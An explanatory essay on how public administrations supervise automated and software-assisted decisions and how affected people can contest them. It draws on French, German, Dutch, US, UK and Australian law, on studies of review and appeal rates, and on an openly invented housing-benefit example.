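# Human oversight of automated decisions in public administration and the right to contest them

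## How officials were supervised, and what changes when software decides

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people monitor decision-making software and can intervene in its decisions. In public administration, tax offices, benefit agencies, immigration services and licensing authorities use such software to decide individual cases or to tell officials how to decide them. The right to contest allows an affected person to challenge a decision, have someone reconsider it and, if it is wrong, get it changed.

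Long before government agencies used computers, superiors checked the work of the officials under them. Citizens who thought an official had wronged them complained to the superior and, from the nineteenth century on, increasingly to a court. These arrangements were based on the assumption that a person had looked at the case at least once. Much of the difficulty with automation in government arises because software removes that first human look.

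### What an administrative decision is

An administrative decision settles a particular person's case with legal force. In German law, according to Günther in *Administrative Justice in Europe*, it is a measure that an authority takes under public law, that regulates an individual case, and that the authority intends to have a direct legal effect on someone outside the administration. A regulation that fixes the income limit for housing benefit does not qualify, because it applies to everyone. A memo in which one official recommends refusal to another does not qualify either, because it has no legal effect outside the administration. A letter telling a tenant that her claim has failed meets every part of the definition. In France, an authority that does not answer a request may thereby have taken an implicit decision, which the person can contest, according to *Ex gratia, hierarchical, mandatory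 (Rapo)*, the government's guidance for citizens on Service-Public.fr.

The category affects what a person can challenge. French administrative courts in principle hear only actions against a decision, as Revue générale du droit's *Le déroulement de la procédure administrative juridictionnelle* (2017) explains. In Germany, access to the courts no longer depends on the form of the measure, but the form still determines which kind of action the claimant must bring. Under the German definition, a risk score that a program writes into a file seems closer to the memo than to the letter. The person it concerns may have to wait for the letter before challenging anything, even if the score has already determined its contents.

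### Weber's hierarchy

The standard account of how a public office controls its own decisions comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes his bureaucracy as an ideal type with a hierarchical, rule-bound, impersonal and disciplined body of professional officials at its core. An ideal type is a deliberately pure model, and Weber did not expect real offices to match it exactly.

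In Weber's model, each official has a fixed area of competence and applies general rules, which take training to learn. Weber insisted in *Bureaucracy* that an office with the power to regulate a matter must do so by general rule, not by a separate command for each case. Officials record their decisions in writing, even after discussing them, and keep the documents in files. A higher office supervises each office, and a superior who was not in the room can use the files to reconstruct who decided what, on which evidence and under which rule. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber added strict discipline and promotion that depends on the judgment of superiors, so subordinates have good reason to care what their superiors think of their files.

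Weber also saw limits to supervision. A higher office may not simply take over a lower one's work, and hierarchies differ in whether the superior corrects a decision itself or leaves the correction to the lower office. Supervisors also need knowledge. Weber thought that a trained permanent official would usually get his way, in the long run, against a minister who was not a specialist. His point applies with some force to a department head who cannot read code.

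Revue générale du droit's textbook *Les institutions administratives* (2013) divides a superior's powers under French law into three, which together amount to hierarchical control. The superior may instruct subordinates before they decide, and French ministries issue several thousand circulars and service notes a year, for instance to make sure that all their staff read a statute the same way. The superior may also annul or amend a decision after it is made, because it is unlawful or unwise. Finally, the superior assigns, grades and disciplines staff.

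In France, a superior who replaces a subordinate's decision normally does so by amending it after it has been made. The superior needs express legal authority to take the decision in the subordinate's place. Once a decision has given somebody a right, the superior can as a rule withdraw it only within four months, and only if it was unlawful. But hierarchical control itself needs no statute; the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, treated it in 1950 as a general principle of law. Subordinates must obey, apart from a narrow duty to refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful and would seriously harm a public interest.

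### Complaints to the superior, and then to a court

No superior can read every file, so superiors used complaints to decide which ones to open. Weber included this in his model of bureaucracy, in which people subject to a lower office could appeal its decisions to a higher one through a regulated procedure.

France still offers two such routes, described in the February 2021 version of Service-Public.fr's *Disputes with the administration*. The citizen can ask the official who took the decision to reconsider it (the *recours gracieux*) or write to that official's superior (the *recours hiérarchique*). For example, someone turned down by a prefect, the state's representative in a French department, can write to the Minister of the Interior. The procedure is simple and free. Within two months of being notified of the decision, the citizen must send a request that explains the facts and the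 legal reasons, with a copy of the decision attached. If the administration doesn't reply within two months, its silence counts as a refusal. The request also interrupts the deadline for going to court, and a new two-month period begins after the refusal. In some fields, including tax and visas, the citizen must complete a compulsory version of this procedure before a judge will hear the case.

The *recours hiérarchique*, often translated into English as "hierarchical appeal", is a form of internal review, in which the public body reconsiders its own decision. An appeal in the stricter sense goes to a tribunal or court independent of that body.

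The German counterpart is the *Widerspruch*, or objection, which a person has one month to lodge with the authority that made the decision. That authority then reconsiders both the legality and the expediency of its decision, according to *Objection*, a guidance page from the German state of Brandenburg. If it stands by the decision, the next higher authority usually rules on the objection. Because reviewing authorities consider expediency, they have more room than a judge and may find a decision lawful but still think it a poor one. German administrative courts, as Günther stresses, exist to protect individual rights and do not supervise the administration in general. The objection is now less widely available, however, because several German states have abolished it for some or all decisions. *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (Mikešić and Schümann-Cohen, 2025) describes it as necessary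 only in some cases, depending on the field and the state.

The weakness of internal review was that the administration judged itself. In nineteenth-century France, ministers acted as judges in disputes about their own departments, and the Conseil d'État's rulings had no force until the head of state signed them. According to teaching materials from Université Paris 1 (2025), a law of 24 May 1872 made the rulings enforceable without that signature, and the Conseil d'État effectively ended the minister's role as judge in its *Cadot* decision of 1889. Administrative tribunals with general jurisdiction were created in 1953 and began work in January 1954, according to Vie publique's *Litiges administration-citoyens* (2023), which eased the workload of an overburdened Conseil d'État.

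German states began to set up separate administrative courts in 1863, in place of control by superior authorities. At first these courts could hear only the types of dispute listed in statute. After the Nazi dictatorship, the new constitution opened the courts to anyone who claims that a public authority has violated their rights. By the second half of the twentieth century, a tenant whose claim had failed could therefore turn first to the authority's own hierarchy and then to judges outside it.

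### From street level to system level

The best-known account of how computers changed this arrangement is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, by the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002). It starts from the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion over what those citizens get. Lipsky argued that such officials make policy because the public experiences government through their routines and shortcuts.

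Officials in the Dutch student grants department once decided who was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang them up to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. The only restraint was that line managers had to sign off on decisions.

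Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Each step the department automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than press a button to accept or reject what the computer proposed. A statute of 1986 set out the assessment in elaborate detail, and the officials were replaced by form processors, who typed in the students' answers. The computer then decided and printed the letter, and a person considered the application only if the student objected. After a further reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered the data themselves, and the system drew income data from the tax authorities and personal data from the municipalities.

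Speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge had the final say. Then a new law moved most of this out of criminal justice. A camera recorded the number plate, and a central collection agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. The prosecutor was now the first official to weigh the case, and did so only if the driver challenged the fine. Under the old system, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might have got a reduction, but the new law did not allow one. In its early days the agency did not print its telephone number on the notice.

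Bovens and Zouridis sort these changes into three stages.

| | Street level | Screen level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, ample discretion | Detailed, little discretion | Detailed, no discretion in carrying them out |

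The stages are approximate. For example, Bovens and Zouridis class the grants agency in 1986 as screen-level, although by then no official considered ordinary applications.

Discretion had moved, though, to the people who designed the systems. They had to choose which definition of income the program would use, what a vague statutory term meant, and which databases to connect. The designers of the student grants system translated the rules on travel costs into an algorithm, and the administrative court rejected their interpretation. That interpretation affected every student the rule covered, whereas a street-level official's misreading would have affected only her own cases. Linking databases required similar choices. Once the grants agency took its income figures from the tax authorities, efficiency required both to define "income" the same way, and choosing that definition is as much a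 political question as a technical one. Bovens and Zouridis regard such work as a form of legislation and ask who checks the people who do it. They want parliament to be able to examine and adjust the translation of law into software, and they propose hardship clauses so that citizens can raise circumstances the program has no field for.

When software decides cases, a superior can still instruct, inspect and discipline caseworkers, but they exercise little judgment for her to correct. The judgments worth inspecting are in the program. This makes her task easier in one respect, because a single good inspection covers every case. But inspecting a program takes different skills, and the people who wrote it may work for a contractor or another agency and not answer to her.

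Automation brought gains. Decisions no longer depended on whether an official looked out of the window and saw who had come by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson on comparable agencies, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems fully supported them. Most of the errors occurred where the system gave only partial support and civil servants relied on it too heavily, an early instance of automation bias.

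Bovens and Zouridis base their claim on only two Dutch agencies, and they limit it to large organisations that process standard cases in bulk. They expect the change to come most easily where the law has an if/then structure. A statute that requires officials to weigh competing interests is much harder to turn into a decision tree. The two researchers leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

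### Kinds of automation

An automated decision, such as the Dutch speeding fine, takes effect without an official having considered the case. With decision support, software scores a case, flags it or recommends an outcome, and an official formally decides. The grants official of the early 1980s had decision support, and his case shows that the formal decision can amount to little more than pressing a button.

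In *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, Ferrari Zumbini (2026) compared eleven legal systems and found that most have no legal definition of an automated administrative decision. Spain defines it as an act that a public body performs entirely by electronic means, with no civil servant directly involved. German law separates fully automated acts, which received their own provision in 2017, from acts that an authority issues with the help of automatic equipment, which the original 1976 statute already covered. French public bodies have described automated decisions more loosely, as a series of calculations and computer instructions that turn data into a result. This description would also cover a program that only advises.

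Austria had to fit automation into a hierarchy of almost exactly the kind Weber described. Under its constitution, the highest state organs direct the administration, and officials must generally follow instructions from above and are accountable for their work. Written decisions normally bear the name and signature of the person who approved them. The Constitutional Court held that automated decisions are still allowed, provided a specific law attributes them to the competent authority and removes the signature requirement.

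The Austrian rulings concern programs that follow fixed rules. Ferrari Zumbini reports that the debate over AI in Austria is still unresolved, and the two kinds of software differ considerably in how they can be supervised. In a fixed-rule program, somebody has written a line such as "if monthly income exceeds €1,800, refuse", and a superior can compare that line with the statute, with help if necessary. A learned model takes its criteria from data. Developers give it many past examples, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs fit them. The resulting model may be accurate, but it contains no written rule that a superior could compare with the law.

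In 2021, French tax authorities began testing image-recognition software that finds undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs. According to press reports, the software had a 30 per cent margin of error and mistook solar panels, among other things, for pools. The authorities used it as decision support, to select taxpayers for officials to examine more closely.

Much of the harm on record came from simple rules, although learned models now attract most of the attention. Australia's Robodebt scheme took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights of the year, and raised debts where the average did not match what people had reported. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, over which the government resigned in 2021, the tax authorities used an algorithm to score families for fraud risk, but it was harsh legal rules that drove thousands of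 families into debt. Under those rules, a mere suspicion or an honest mistake could lead the authorities to reclaim all the benefit a family had received.

### One refusal in two offices

In an invented case, Anna Novak earns €1,100 a month and rents a flat in a city that pays housing benefit to tenants who earn no more than €1,800. Another woman with the same name and date of birth lives across town and earns €1,400. The housing office adds the two incomes, gets €2,500 and refuses the first woman's claim.

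In a paper office, a caseworker puts Novak's application and wage slips in a file and writes to the tax office for a certificate of income. The tax office sends back two certificates, with different addresses and employers. An attentive caseworker will see the problem, but a hurried one may add the two incomes together and draft a refusal. His section head receives the draft for signature with both certificates attached, so she may notice the mistake. If she signs anyway, Novak gets a refusal letter with an official's name on it and complains to the head of the housing office. He sends for the file, finds that one certificate belongs to someone else, amends the decision and speaks to the caseworker about the mistake. Novak gets her money some weeks late, but this mistake affects no one else's claim.

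In the automated office, Novak fills in a form online. The program looks her up in an income register by name and date of birth alone, finds two records, and combines them as if they belonged to one person. It adds the incomes, finds that the €2,500 total is over the €1,800 limit, and sends the refusal the same night. No caseworker has made a mistake, so the section head has no one to correct, and her weekly figures count the claim as one dealt with within a day.

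Novak objects, and an official opens the case for the first time. He sees a single figure, €2,500, from the same register. His office never had the two certificates with their different addresses, so he may well believe the figure. If he doubts it and asks for wage slips, he can grant Novak her benefit, but the matching rule will keep joining other people's records, including those of the second Anna Novak if she ever applies. The section head cannot order a change because the analysts who wrote the rule three years ago, for a register that several agencies share, work at the tax authority and do not report to her.

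Decision support would put a caseworker back into the process before the letter goes out. The program recommends refusal, and he confirms it along with forty other recommendations that morning. His name is on the letter and the section head can ask him to explain it, but he had only the €2,500 figure in front of him when he confirmed the refusal.

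## Which errors supervision finds and which errors appeals find

The head of the housing office has two ways to learn that the program joins the records of people who share a name and date of birth. He can have someone check a batch of decisions, or he can wait for a person like Anna Novak to object. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a paper on how the US Congress oversees federal agencies, called these methods police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, Congress inspects some of an agency's work on its own initiative. With fire alarms, Congress gives citizens and interest groups procedures for examining decisions and complaining about them, and investigates when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms usually take Congress less effort, and that a legislature relying on them has not given up oversight.

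The American lawyer Jerry Mashaw trusted supervision more than appeals. In 1970 the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a welfare agency must offer recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Courts came to treat due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, largely as a matter of giving people chances to argue their case. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) recounts how Mashaw soon questioned whether such chances were enough in agencies that handle claims in bulk. He looked to how managers design, supervise and keep improving a system. In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), his study of disability claims at the US Social Security Administration, he described a model of administration in which officials try to minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of the decision process. By that measure, a hearing that corrects one claim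 is expensive compared with an instruction that corrects a thousand, although someone must first notice that the thousand are wrong.

### What each checker can see

A supervisor chooses which cases to review. If she draws them at random, she will see awards as well as refusals, including the files of people who would never complain. An official who handles challenges sees only cases in which the affected person felt wronged and thought an objection worth the trouble.

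Supervisors and claimants also know different things. Novak knows what she earns, who employs her and that she has never lived across town. She doesn't know that a program combined two records, and she can't learn this from a letter that gives only a total. A supervisor can look up the matching rule and compare the results of thousands of claims, but she has never seen Novak's wage slips.

Comparing cases can also expose unfairness that no single file would show. Mashaw's *How Much of What Quality?* discussed evidence that award rates varied widely among the judges who ruled on US disability claims. A claimant who loses before a strict judge cannot tell from her own file that another judge would have granted the claim.

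The kind of error determines how many cases one finding can correct. A systematic error is a fault in rules, data or code that produces the same wrong result in every case of a kind, as the matching rule does. Scattered errors are separate mistakes, such as one caseworker misreading a wage slip and another losing a certificate, and finding one corrects a single case. Finding one instance of a systematic error can lead to the correction of every case it affected, but only if someone asks what caused it. Otherwise people can go on challenging their decisions one by one for a long time, as they did in Michigan, where unemployment software wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

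Either method can uncover a systematic error. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022), an investigation by the inspector general of the US health department, gives an example. Medicare Advantage is the privately run part of Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. One insurer refused to pay $668 for a cancer patient's radiation therapy because, it said, nobody had obtained approval in advance. The clinic disputed this and sent a screenshot of the approval. The insurer then discovered that its system had misread the approved dates, paid the bill and corrected the system.

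In the other case, nobody had reported a problem. An insurer's program should have sent claims from providers with several taxpayer numbers to a member of staff to choose the right number. Instead the program selected one itself, and a physical therapy provider in the insurer's network appeared to be outside it. The insurer refused the provider's $108 claim and noticed the mistake only when the inspectors asked for the file. It told them that the same fault might have affected 163 more claims. A provider might reasonably decide that $108 is not worth a dispute, and the providers who submitted the other claims may have decided the same about theirs.

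### How many cases a checker has to open

A simple probability calculation shows roughly when patrols work and when alarms do. Suppose that the housing office decides 100,000 claims a year and that its program has two faults. The first is that it counts child maintenance twice as income, which affects 5 per cent of claims, or 5,000 people. The second is that its matching rule joins strangers' records, as it did Novak's, in 0.1 per cent of claims, or 100 people.

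Let *p* be the share of cases that a fault affects, and *d* the probability that a checker who opens an affected file will spot it. A file drawn at random then reveals the fault with probability *pd*, and fails to reveal it with probability 1 − *pd*. The chance that *n* files all fail to reveal it is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. So the probability of finding the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

A fairly good checker, with *d* = 0.8, who opens 50 files has an 87 per cent chance of finding the double counting but only about a 4 per cent chance of finding the matching fault. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding the matching fault, she would have to open 2,000 files, which at half an hour each would take more than half a working year. For a 95 per cent chance, she would have to open over 3,700.

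Now suppose the office relies on challenges from the 100 people affected by the matching fault. If each has a 10 per cent chance of challenging the decision, and 70 per cent of challenges succeed, each person has a 7 per cent chance of winning. The probability that at least one wins is 1 − 0.93¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. For this rare fault, the alarm does better than a checker with 2,000 files. But its value depends heavily on how likely people are to complain. If each person has only a 1 per cent chance of challenging, the probability that at least one wins drops to about 50 per cent.

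These figures assume independence, meaning that the outcome for one file or person does not change the probabilities for the next. This is often untrue in real offices. Suppose *d* is 0.8 because four reviewers in five know to look for double counting and the fifth never does. If the office picks one reviewer at random to read all 50 files, its chance of finding the fault is about 74 per cent instead of 87, because the fifth reviewer would miss it in every file. Claimants' responses can be linked too. If all 100 people receive the same letter with the same unexplained total, whatever keeps one of them from objecting will probably stop the others as well.

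The checker's skill can matter less than her sources. If she relies on the same income register as the program, as the official who handled Novak's objection did, her *d* is close to zero and a larger sample hardly helps. At *d* = 0.01, opening 2,000 files gives a 2 per cent chance of finding the matching fault. She may also lean towards the program's answer because she has seen it. A useful check needs evidence from outside the system, such as wage slips from the claimant or a fresh certificate from an employer. Checking fifty files that way may well be more useful than checking several thousand against the register.

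Appeals are unlikely to find errors that favor the claimant. If the program left out part of a tenant's income and paid her too much, she would have little reason to object, even if she noticed. Appeals by refused claimants won't reveal that mistake either. The office may discover it years later and ask for the money back. A random check that includes awards can find it earlier, while the debt is still small.

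### A patrol that changed nothing

The best test of supervision comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. About 90 judges at the Board reconsider the department's decisions on benefits, mostly for disability. A veteran who loses there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the department.

In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme in which a team of full-time lawyers read a random 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the decision before issuing it. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) treated this as a natural experiment, using the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Because the selection was random, the reviewed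 and unreviewed drafts should have been alike in every other way, so the researchers could attribute any later difference between them to the review.

Veterans appealed against reviewed decisions about as often as unreviewed ones, and the court found fault with both at about the same rate.

The trouble lay in what the reviewers counted as an error and what the Board wanted from the count, not in the sample size, since even 5 per cent of the Board's usual 50,000 decisions a year is 2,500 drafts. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the reviewers applied an extremely deferential standard. The Board used their results to report an accuracy rate of 91 to 95 per cent to Congress and the public. Stricter reviewers would have corrected more drafts and lowered that rate. David Ames, who co-wrote the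 study, had run the review office and had come to suspect that its work did veterans no good.

SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, by two of the same authors, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, gives a measure of the leniency. The reviewers found defective reasons one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed against decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court reversed them or sent them back three-quarters of the time. That figure covers only decisions that veterans chose to appeal, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the approved decisions were bad. The comparison of reviewed with unreviewed drafts avoids this problem because it includes decisions that nobody appealed.

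If the memoranda had taught all the judges to write better decisions, reviewed and unreviewed drafts would have improved together, and the experiment would have missed the gain. But the programme's direct purpose was to correct decisions before they were issued, and that effect should have appeared in the reviewed group. The judges also had little time for learning. Ho and Marcus describe judges who had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, each typically with thousands of pages of exhibits.

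These were human decisions, and the reviewers looked for legal errors in individual drafts. A team that inspects a program's rules has a different job, but it could fail in the same way if the department that runs the program also decides what counts as an error and then publishes the score. In a later audit, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Board was still checking random samples of drafts for errors that it defined itself. The Board also monitored what the court did with its decisions, but it had not fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors.

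The result is awkward for Mashaw's case, because he and later scholars hoped that roughly this kind of internal management would succeed where hearings had not. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that accuracy still needs management within the agency, combined with outside intervention and oversight by the people with a stake in the decisions. The Board's history supports at least part of this. The court's rulings exposed the reviewers' leniency, and the court saw those decisions only because veterans had appealed.

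### How often people challenge, and how often they win

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a UK benefit that helps with the extra costs of long-term disability. A health professional usually assesses the claimant, and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) then decides the claim. Anyone who disagrees with the decision must ask for an internal review, called a "mandatory reconsideration", before appealing to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions made in England and Wales between January 2021 and December 2025 through both stages.

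Medicare Advantage insurers require doctors to get advance approval for many treatments, and some use AI to review the requests. A patient can challenge a refusal, usually with the doctor's help. Medicare calls this an appeal, but its first stage is an internal review by the insurer that refused. The figures for 2024 come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers in more detail one month's requests to move patients into skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay.

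| Decisions | Challenged | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 million first PIP decisions | 20% by internal review | Award changed in 16% of completed reviews | DWP |
| The same decisions | 7% by appeal | Tribunals overturned 65% of those they heard | DWP |
| 2.6 million reviews of existing PIP awards | 12% by internal review | Award changed in 28% of completed reviews | DWP |
| The same reviews | 4% by appeal | Tribunals overturned 80% of those they heard | DWP |
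| 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 11.5% by internal review | Insurers overturned 80.7%, in full or in part | KFF |
| Refusals of nursing facility care, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 18% by internal review | Insurers overturned 95% | HHS OIG |

In the British PIP figures, challenges are a percentage of all decisions, including those that gave the claimant everything she asked for, whereas in the American Medicare figures they are a percentage of refusals. Some recent PIP cases were still under way when DWP compiled its figures, so the numbers of appeals and reversals may rise.

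Most people who lose at the internal review stage of a PIP claim do not appeal. About five in six reviews of first decisions left the award unchanged, but only 34 per cent of completed reviews led to an appeal. Of the people who appealed, 19 per cent got a better decision from DWP before a hearing, and for reviews of existing awards the share was 45 per cent. Many of these claimants had already asked DWP to reconsider, but it changed its decision only after they appealed to a tribunal.

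Tribunals overturned 65 per cent of the first decisions they heard, but only 3 per cent of all first decisions. Neither figure shows how often DWP's decisions are wrong.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Nobody can work out the error rate from the reversal rate without knowing who challenges. For example, an office might issue 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. If half of the wrongly refused people and 2 per cent of the rightly refused challenge the decision, there are 50 justified challenges and 18 unjustified ones. A reviewer who gets every case right would reverse about 74 per cent of the challenged refusals, although only 10 per cent of all refusals were wrong. The reversal rate would be about the same if 740 of the refusals were wrong and the wrongly refused people were no more likely to challenge than anyone else.

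The Medicare Advantage figures leave almost as much uncertainty. Insurers reversed about 9 per cent of all their refusals after a challenge and upheld about 2 per cent, and nobody challenged the rest. Even if the insurers judged every challenge correctly, anywhere from about 9 to 98 per cent of all refusals could have been wrong.

A reversal may also reflect something other than a mistake, since the original request may have lacked necessary documents, as KFF points out, and the challenge may have supplied them. Reversal rates also vary widely between insurers. Kaiser reversed 51.0 per cent of the refusals its members challenged, and Centene 95.5 per cent. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*, a notice from an association of state agencies for ageing and disability, summarises the inspector general's findings on two other kinds of care after hospital. Insurers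 reversed 36 per cent of challenged refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, where the rate ranged from 14 to 86 per cent across insurers.

To learn the error rate, someone has to check refusals that nobody challenged, as HHS OIG did in its 2022 investigation. It drew a random sample of 250 refusals of advance approval that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts compared every file with Medicare's coverage rules, and doctors read the medical records in some of the cases. HHS OIG estimated that 13 per cent of the refusals were of requests that met the rules. By contrast, insurers had reversed about 75 per cent of the refusals that patients and providers challenged between 2014 and 2016.

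The two percentages are not fully comparable, because they come from different years, the earlier one also covers refusals to pay for treatment already given, and some challenges will have succeeded because of new documents. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that the reversal rate would be a misleading estimate of error.

The inspectors found that insurers had corrected only about 3 of the 13 percentage points of wrongful refusals within three months, mostly because somebody challenged the refusal. Every wrongful refusal in the sample that a patient or provider had challenged ended in approval, though not always quickly. One woman with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a scan that the doctors on the inspectors' panel thought the insurer should have approved at once.

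A high reversal rate is still a good reason to look further. In the 2026 investigation, the contractor naviHealth had processed half of all requests for nursing facility care and refused 14 per cent of them. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the refusals that patients challenged, which raised concerns at HHS OIG about the refusals that nobody had challenged. A supervisor with limited time could start with a random sample of those unchallenged refusals.

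### Who uses the right to challenge

Relying on challenges seems to favour people who are persistent and well advised. Marcus and colleagues describe a similar problem in US state courts, where banks, landlords and government agencies, nearly always with lawyers, pursue individuals who mostly have none. These individuals have the right to notice, a hearing and an appeal, but millions cannot make meaningful use of it, and many lose by default because they never respond. The comparison with benefit claims is loose because these cases concern debts, evictions and child support, and the individual is usually the defendant. But someone who cannot answer a debt collector's summons will probably also struggle to object to a benefit office's decision.

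Unequal use of appeals matters fully when errors are scattered, because each wronged person has to win her own case, and those who don't appeal get no remedy. When an error is systematic, one persistent claimant can in principle help everyone else affected, provided that the office traces the cause and corrects the other cases. Unequal use then does little harm as long as at least one affected person is likely to complain. The danger is greatest when an error mainly affects people who rarely do. In the housing office, lowering each person's chance of challenging a decision from 10 per cent to 1 per cent cut the probability of discovering the error from near certainty to about a half.

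One reply is that officials can make challenges easier to win. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), a case about a father jailed for unpaid child support, the US Supreme Court did not require the state to give him a lawyer, but it did require other safeguards. Marcus and colleagues read this as obliging judges in such cases to actively ask about the parent's ability to pay. Benefit offices can do something similar. In 2019, when PIP claimants asked for reconsideration, DWP began contacting them where appropriate to collect more evidence. The share of reviews that changed an award rose from 23 per cent that January to 39 per cent in December.

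That is encouraging, but DWP had no comparison group, and something else may have contributed to the rise. The share has since fallen back to 26 per cent in the quarter ending April 2026. The calls went only to people who had already asked for a review, so they helped claimants who could not put their evidence together on their own but did nothing for the larger number who never objected. To reach those people, an office would have to contact a sample of refused claimants who have not objected and ask whether the facts in the decision are right.

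Another response is automatic review, in which a second official reconsiders certain decisions whether or not anyone complains. This removes the advantage that persistent people have. But the Veterans' Board's programme was also automatic, and veterans whose cases it happened to select did no better than the others. An automatic review needs a reviewer who has independent evidence and no stake in reporting a low error rate.

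Supervision can also focus on groups that seem to fare badly. In the 2026 investigation, insurers and their contractors refused 40 per cent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent of requests from everyone else. The difference may have a medical explanation, and HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's administrators look into the reasons. A resident could not have learned of this pattern from their own refusal letter.

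The office can learn from a successful challenge where to look for similar errors. Suppose Novak wins and the official who handles her case notices that the program found two people with her name and date of birth. Suppose also that 1,000 of the year's 100,000 claims involve such a double match, and that the program wrongly joined the records in 100 of them. The fault then affects 10 per cent of claims in that group, compared with 0.1 per cent of all claims. A checker who has the wage slips and the same 80 per cent chance of spotting the fault needs to check only 50 files from the group for a 98 per cent chance of finding another case. Those files will include claims from people who never thought of complaining.

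## Establishing whether a decision may be automated and which safeguards apply

Before the housing office works out how to check its program's refusals, it has to establish whether the program may refuse anyone at all. That depends on five questions:

1. Does the program's output count as a decision in law?
2. Does a statute allow a machine to take that decision?
3. Does the case call for discretion?
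4. How serious is the effect on the person?
5. Does an official take a real enough part that the rules on automation no longer apply?

Legal systems use different criteria to determine whether a decision may be automated and which safeguards apply. Under German administrative law, the criteria are whether a statute permits automation and whether the decision involves discretion. Under EU data protection law, they are the decision's effect on the person and the official's part in making it. Canadian federal policy relies mostly on the effect. More than one set of rules can apply to the same decision. For example, a German authority has to comply separately with national procedure law and EU data protection law.

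### When a computer's output is a decision

A letter that refuses housing benefit is plainly a decision. The courts have had to work out whether the same is true when software produces a letter that no official intended or a score that nobody sends to the person concerned.

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest, and wanted the tax office to waive the interest. An official keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. In the letter the computer produced, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including the interest. Pintarich paid it, but the office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

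In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of Australia's Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had never concluded that the office should waive the interest, so the letter did not express a decision. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that decisions made without human mental processes were fast becoming unremarkable and that the legal definition of a decision had to change accordingly. He also objected to letting an authority disown something it had communicated as if it were a decision.

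On the majority's reasoning, a public body could withdraw a favourable letter on the ground that nobody had thought about it, and a person refused by a computer might have no decision to challenge. The ruling's reach is limited, however, because legislators can remove the problem with a single clause. Australian social security law allows the head of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to take decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to take the minister's benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. Austrian tax law, as Ferrari Zumbini notes, treats automated decisions as approved by the competent authority and does not require a signature.

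In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice broadened what counts as a decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA which data it had used and how it had weighted them. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy, described its method only in outline, and argued that the banks made the decisions.

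The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the company that calculated the score, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

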